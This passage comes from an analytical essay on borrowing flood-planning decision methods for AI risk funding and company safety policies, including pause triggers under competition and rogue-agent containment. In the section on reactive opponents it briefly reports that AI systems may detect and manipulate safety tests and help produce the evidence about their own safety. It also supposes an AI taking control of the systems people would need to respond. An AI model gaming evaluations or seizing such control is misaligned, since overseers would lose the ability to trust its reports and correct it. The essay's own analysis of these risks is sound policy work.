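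Williams and Freund nevertheless prefer the new policy on balance, because they had doubted that Anthropic would pause under the old one. The old policy had an "escape clause" that let Anthropic lower its protections if competitors did not have similar ones, and it gave Anthropic a reason not to admit that a model had reached a threshold. Version 3.0 adds regular risk reports, although Anthropic still judges most of its own progress.

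A small example with invented numbers shows how competition affects a trigger. Two companies reach the same threshold. Each loses 10 from the danger unless both pause, in which case each loses 2. Pausing adds a further loss of 1 if the rival also pauses and 4 if it doesn't. A company that continues therefore loses 10, while one that pauses loses 3 if its rival also pauses and 14 if it doesn't. Pausing is better if the company thinks its rival is more than about 36% likely to pause. If pausing alone adds a loss of 12 instead of 4, the required likelihood rises to about 63%.

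A conditional promise can therefore work where an unconditional one would fail, as long as each company can check what the other is doing. But if continuing alone brings more than 7 in extra business, each company does better by continuing no matter what its rival does, and only outside enforcement can make them keep to the trigger. Ambiguous thresholds make agreement even harder. Mengesha cites climate experiments in which cooperation collapsed when players were unsure where a catastrophic threshold lay, even though they would have preferred to cooperate.

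Anthropic's fourth threshold would be hard to apply today. METR's estimate of the company's acceleration uses a different baseline, but its range is wide enough that a model could fall on either side of a threshold of two. Anthropic had issued three more versions of the policy by the end of May 2026, so the wording may change before anyone can settle the measurement.

Companies can make some sacrifices despite competition. OpenAI, for example, shelved GPT-6.1 Astra without waiting for its rivals to do the same. But holding back one model is a smaller sacrifice than an open-ended pause, because the company can keep working on the next one.

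### No tested simulation model

Nobody can check a model of catastrophic loss of control against past cases the way flood engineers check theirs against tide records. *The Role of Risk Modeling in Advanced AI Risk Management* (2025) contrasts the rigorous risk models used in nuclear power and aviation with "fragmented" practice in AI.

Gan's results show how much the best plan can depend on an untested assumption. Gan models whether extra computing power for safety should come from customers or from capability research. In one version, the best fixed plan takes it all from customers and leaves research with 50% of the total. If customers' benefits from more computing power level off faster than Gan first assumed, the best plan cuts research to 38%. Gan describes that assumption as a choice about how to value services, not an estimate.

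Scenario discovery on such a model might identify the conditions under which the 80/20 split fails in the model, but perhaps not those under which it fails in the world. Defence planners have had the same problem with wars they have never fought, although they can test weapons and study past battles.

Analysts can still use small models to find out which disagreements matter. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) recommends using forecasts to structure scenarios rather than as "point estimates to optimize around". Cyber defence is a good place to start building testable models, because attacks happen often enough to compare with predictions.

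### Change faster than institutions decide

In Gan's baseline scenario, which draws on work by the AI Futures Project, AI goes from automating coding to outperforming top experts in 18 months. A board that met every six months would have about three chances to change course in that time. Monitoring every five years, as in the Thames plan, might miss the transition altogether.

Existing procedures can exclude AI risks until it is too late to prepare. Mengesha and colleagues point out that Britain's National Security Risk Assessment leaves out emerging risks more than two years away. To produce a method in time, a three-year research programme would have to start before the risk was eligible for the assessment.

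Testing more often is only a partial solution. In 2024 Anthropic lengthened the interval between its comprehensive assessments from three months to six, because frequent testing left teams too little time to improve their methods. Laboratory trials take so long that companies have already replaced the models by the time the results arrive. A funder could treat an old result as a minimum for newer models and act on weaker evidence about them.

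Approving actions in advance saves time once a trigger is met, but slow work may need money before then. In Gan's model, a constant increase in safety research lowers the assumed probability of catastrophe from 75% to 58%. If more of the added spending comes early, the probability falls to 51% at the same cost to customers, because knowledge gained early is useful for longer. The 75% comes from a scenario, not from data, but the result is a reason to keep any uncommitted reserve small.

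### Opponents, companies and AI systems that react

Attackers look for gaps in a defence, as military opponents do, and companies can look for ways around a rule. *From Educational Analytics to AI Governance* (2025) describes firms that split their systems into modules to avoid regulatory thresholds and spread functions across jurisdictions. An AI system under test may also help produce the evidence about its own safety, a problem military planners have not had. Anthropic warns that its models may become better at detecting and manipulating tests, and that AI might eventually do much of the research used to assess its risks.

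A plan's success today is therefore weak evidence of how it will do once others respond. Knowing that attackers will adapt also does not tell a funder which way to move the split. The small model can represent adaptation by making misuse less tractable, which lowers a. In F1, where misuse is the larger risk, the best share for misuse is 90% if a = 2. If attackers halve a, the best share rises to 97%, because more of the harm is left to prevent. If they reduce a to 0.2, the best share falls to 59%, because spending on misuse then achieves too little.

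Analysts can include reactions to the plan in each future they consider, and ask a red team to attack the plan after seeing it. Evaluators can avoid relying on one AI system's account of another. *Adaptive Regulation of Emerging Technologies, Risks and Reactions* recommends that, when people may get around a regulation, preparations should cover coping with harm as well as preventing it. For misuse, that could mean faster vaccines or backup systems for hospitals. Coping is much harder if an AI system has already taken control of what people would need to respond.

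### Irreversible failure without gradual warning

Flood planners can usually measure the water as it rises. The first clear signal of an engineered pandemic or a permanent loss of control could be the disaster itself, in which case a trigger for changing the plan would come too late to prevent it. After a permanent loss of control, people would also be unable to revise the plan.

The players in RAND's rogue-agent exercise similarly wanted the government to build its response capabilities before a crisis. The pilot by Mengesha and colleagues suggests starting with containment, because the capabilities that only the worst scenarios required all involved containing computing power, models, deployed systems or infrastructure. The list of these capabilities is based on a few ratings and seven existential scenarios, but it is specific enough for governments to check whether they have the necessary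 legal powers and staff.

Guaranteed minimum funding for work on each risk, as in the funder's pathway, can pay for such preparations without waiting for a signal. The right minimum remains deeply uncertain, and adding more signposts cannot resolve that uncertainty.

### Safety work that may speed up AI

Research that makes AI more reliable can also make it more useful and encourage companies to build and deploy it faster, whereas strengthening a sea wall does not make the sea rise. *A Pigouvian Matchmaker Mechanism for De-escalating the AGI Race* (2026) observes that funders support alignment projects without consistently measuring how much those projects also advance AI capabilities. Researchers still dispute the safety benefit of some work, such as interpretability (the study of models' internal workings).

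Work on one risk may increase the other. *Misalignment or misuse?* (2025) argues that techniques for precise control over AI behaviour could help malicious people as well as developers. In the small model, when M is 10, C is 20 and both risks have a tractability of 2, the 20/80 split, which favours loss of control, is slightly better than 50/50. Now suppose that loss-of-control research increases misuse in proportion to its share of the budget. If spending the whole budget on it would increase misuse by more than about 8%, 50/50 becomes the better split. The threshold is this low because the two splits were nearly tied.

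In Gan's model, safety research that also improves capabilities shortens delays and reduces the loss to customers. A regulator who knew about this effect could justify more safety research. Under one set of assumptions, not knowing about it leads to a regret of up to 5.9 percentage points. Finding out whether the effect exists would remove that regret, but finding out whether safety research is unproductive would not reduce it. Studying tractability is still valuable in the small model because the funder there can move money from one risk to the other, whereas Gan's regulator has no separate budget for misuse.

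Funders could ask applicants to assess side effects, as *Misalignment or misuse?* recommends for technical papers. Among projects with similar safety benefits, they could also favour those that do less to advance AI. Applicants would have a reason to understate the side effects, so outside reviewers should check the largest grants. Some effects will still be impossible to measure before publication.

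### Which parts of the methods survive

The parts that depend least on accurate simulation and slow, visible change survive best:

| Part of the methods | Use for AI | Condition or limit |
|---|---|---|
| Searching a plan for weak assumptions | Survives | Leaders must let critics question the plan |
| No-regret measures | Survive | Someone must estimate costs and test several futures |
| Small models and regret calculations | Survive as aids to argument | They show which assumptions matter, not which are true |
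| Large-scale scenario discovery | Mostly does not survive yet | It needs models that people can test, perhaps starting with cyberattacks |
| Triggers for cheap, prepared actions | Survive | Someone must measure the signpost before a newer model makes the result obsolete |
| Triggers for costly unilateral action | Unreliable under competition | They need verified commitments from rivals or outside enforcement |
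| Waiting for a signal of irreversible harm | Does not survive | Prevention and containment must start earlier |
| Periodic reviews | Survive | They must happen every few months and lead to quick decisions |

A foundation can make more use of triggers than an AI company can. If it moves ten percentage points of its budget from misuse to loss of control, it does not lose customers to another foundation. It may disappoint grantees or find too few specialists to hire, but it can plan for both. A company that pauses its most profitable work gives its rivals an advantage, so the same trigger would be less credible in the company's safety policy.
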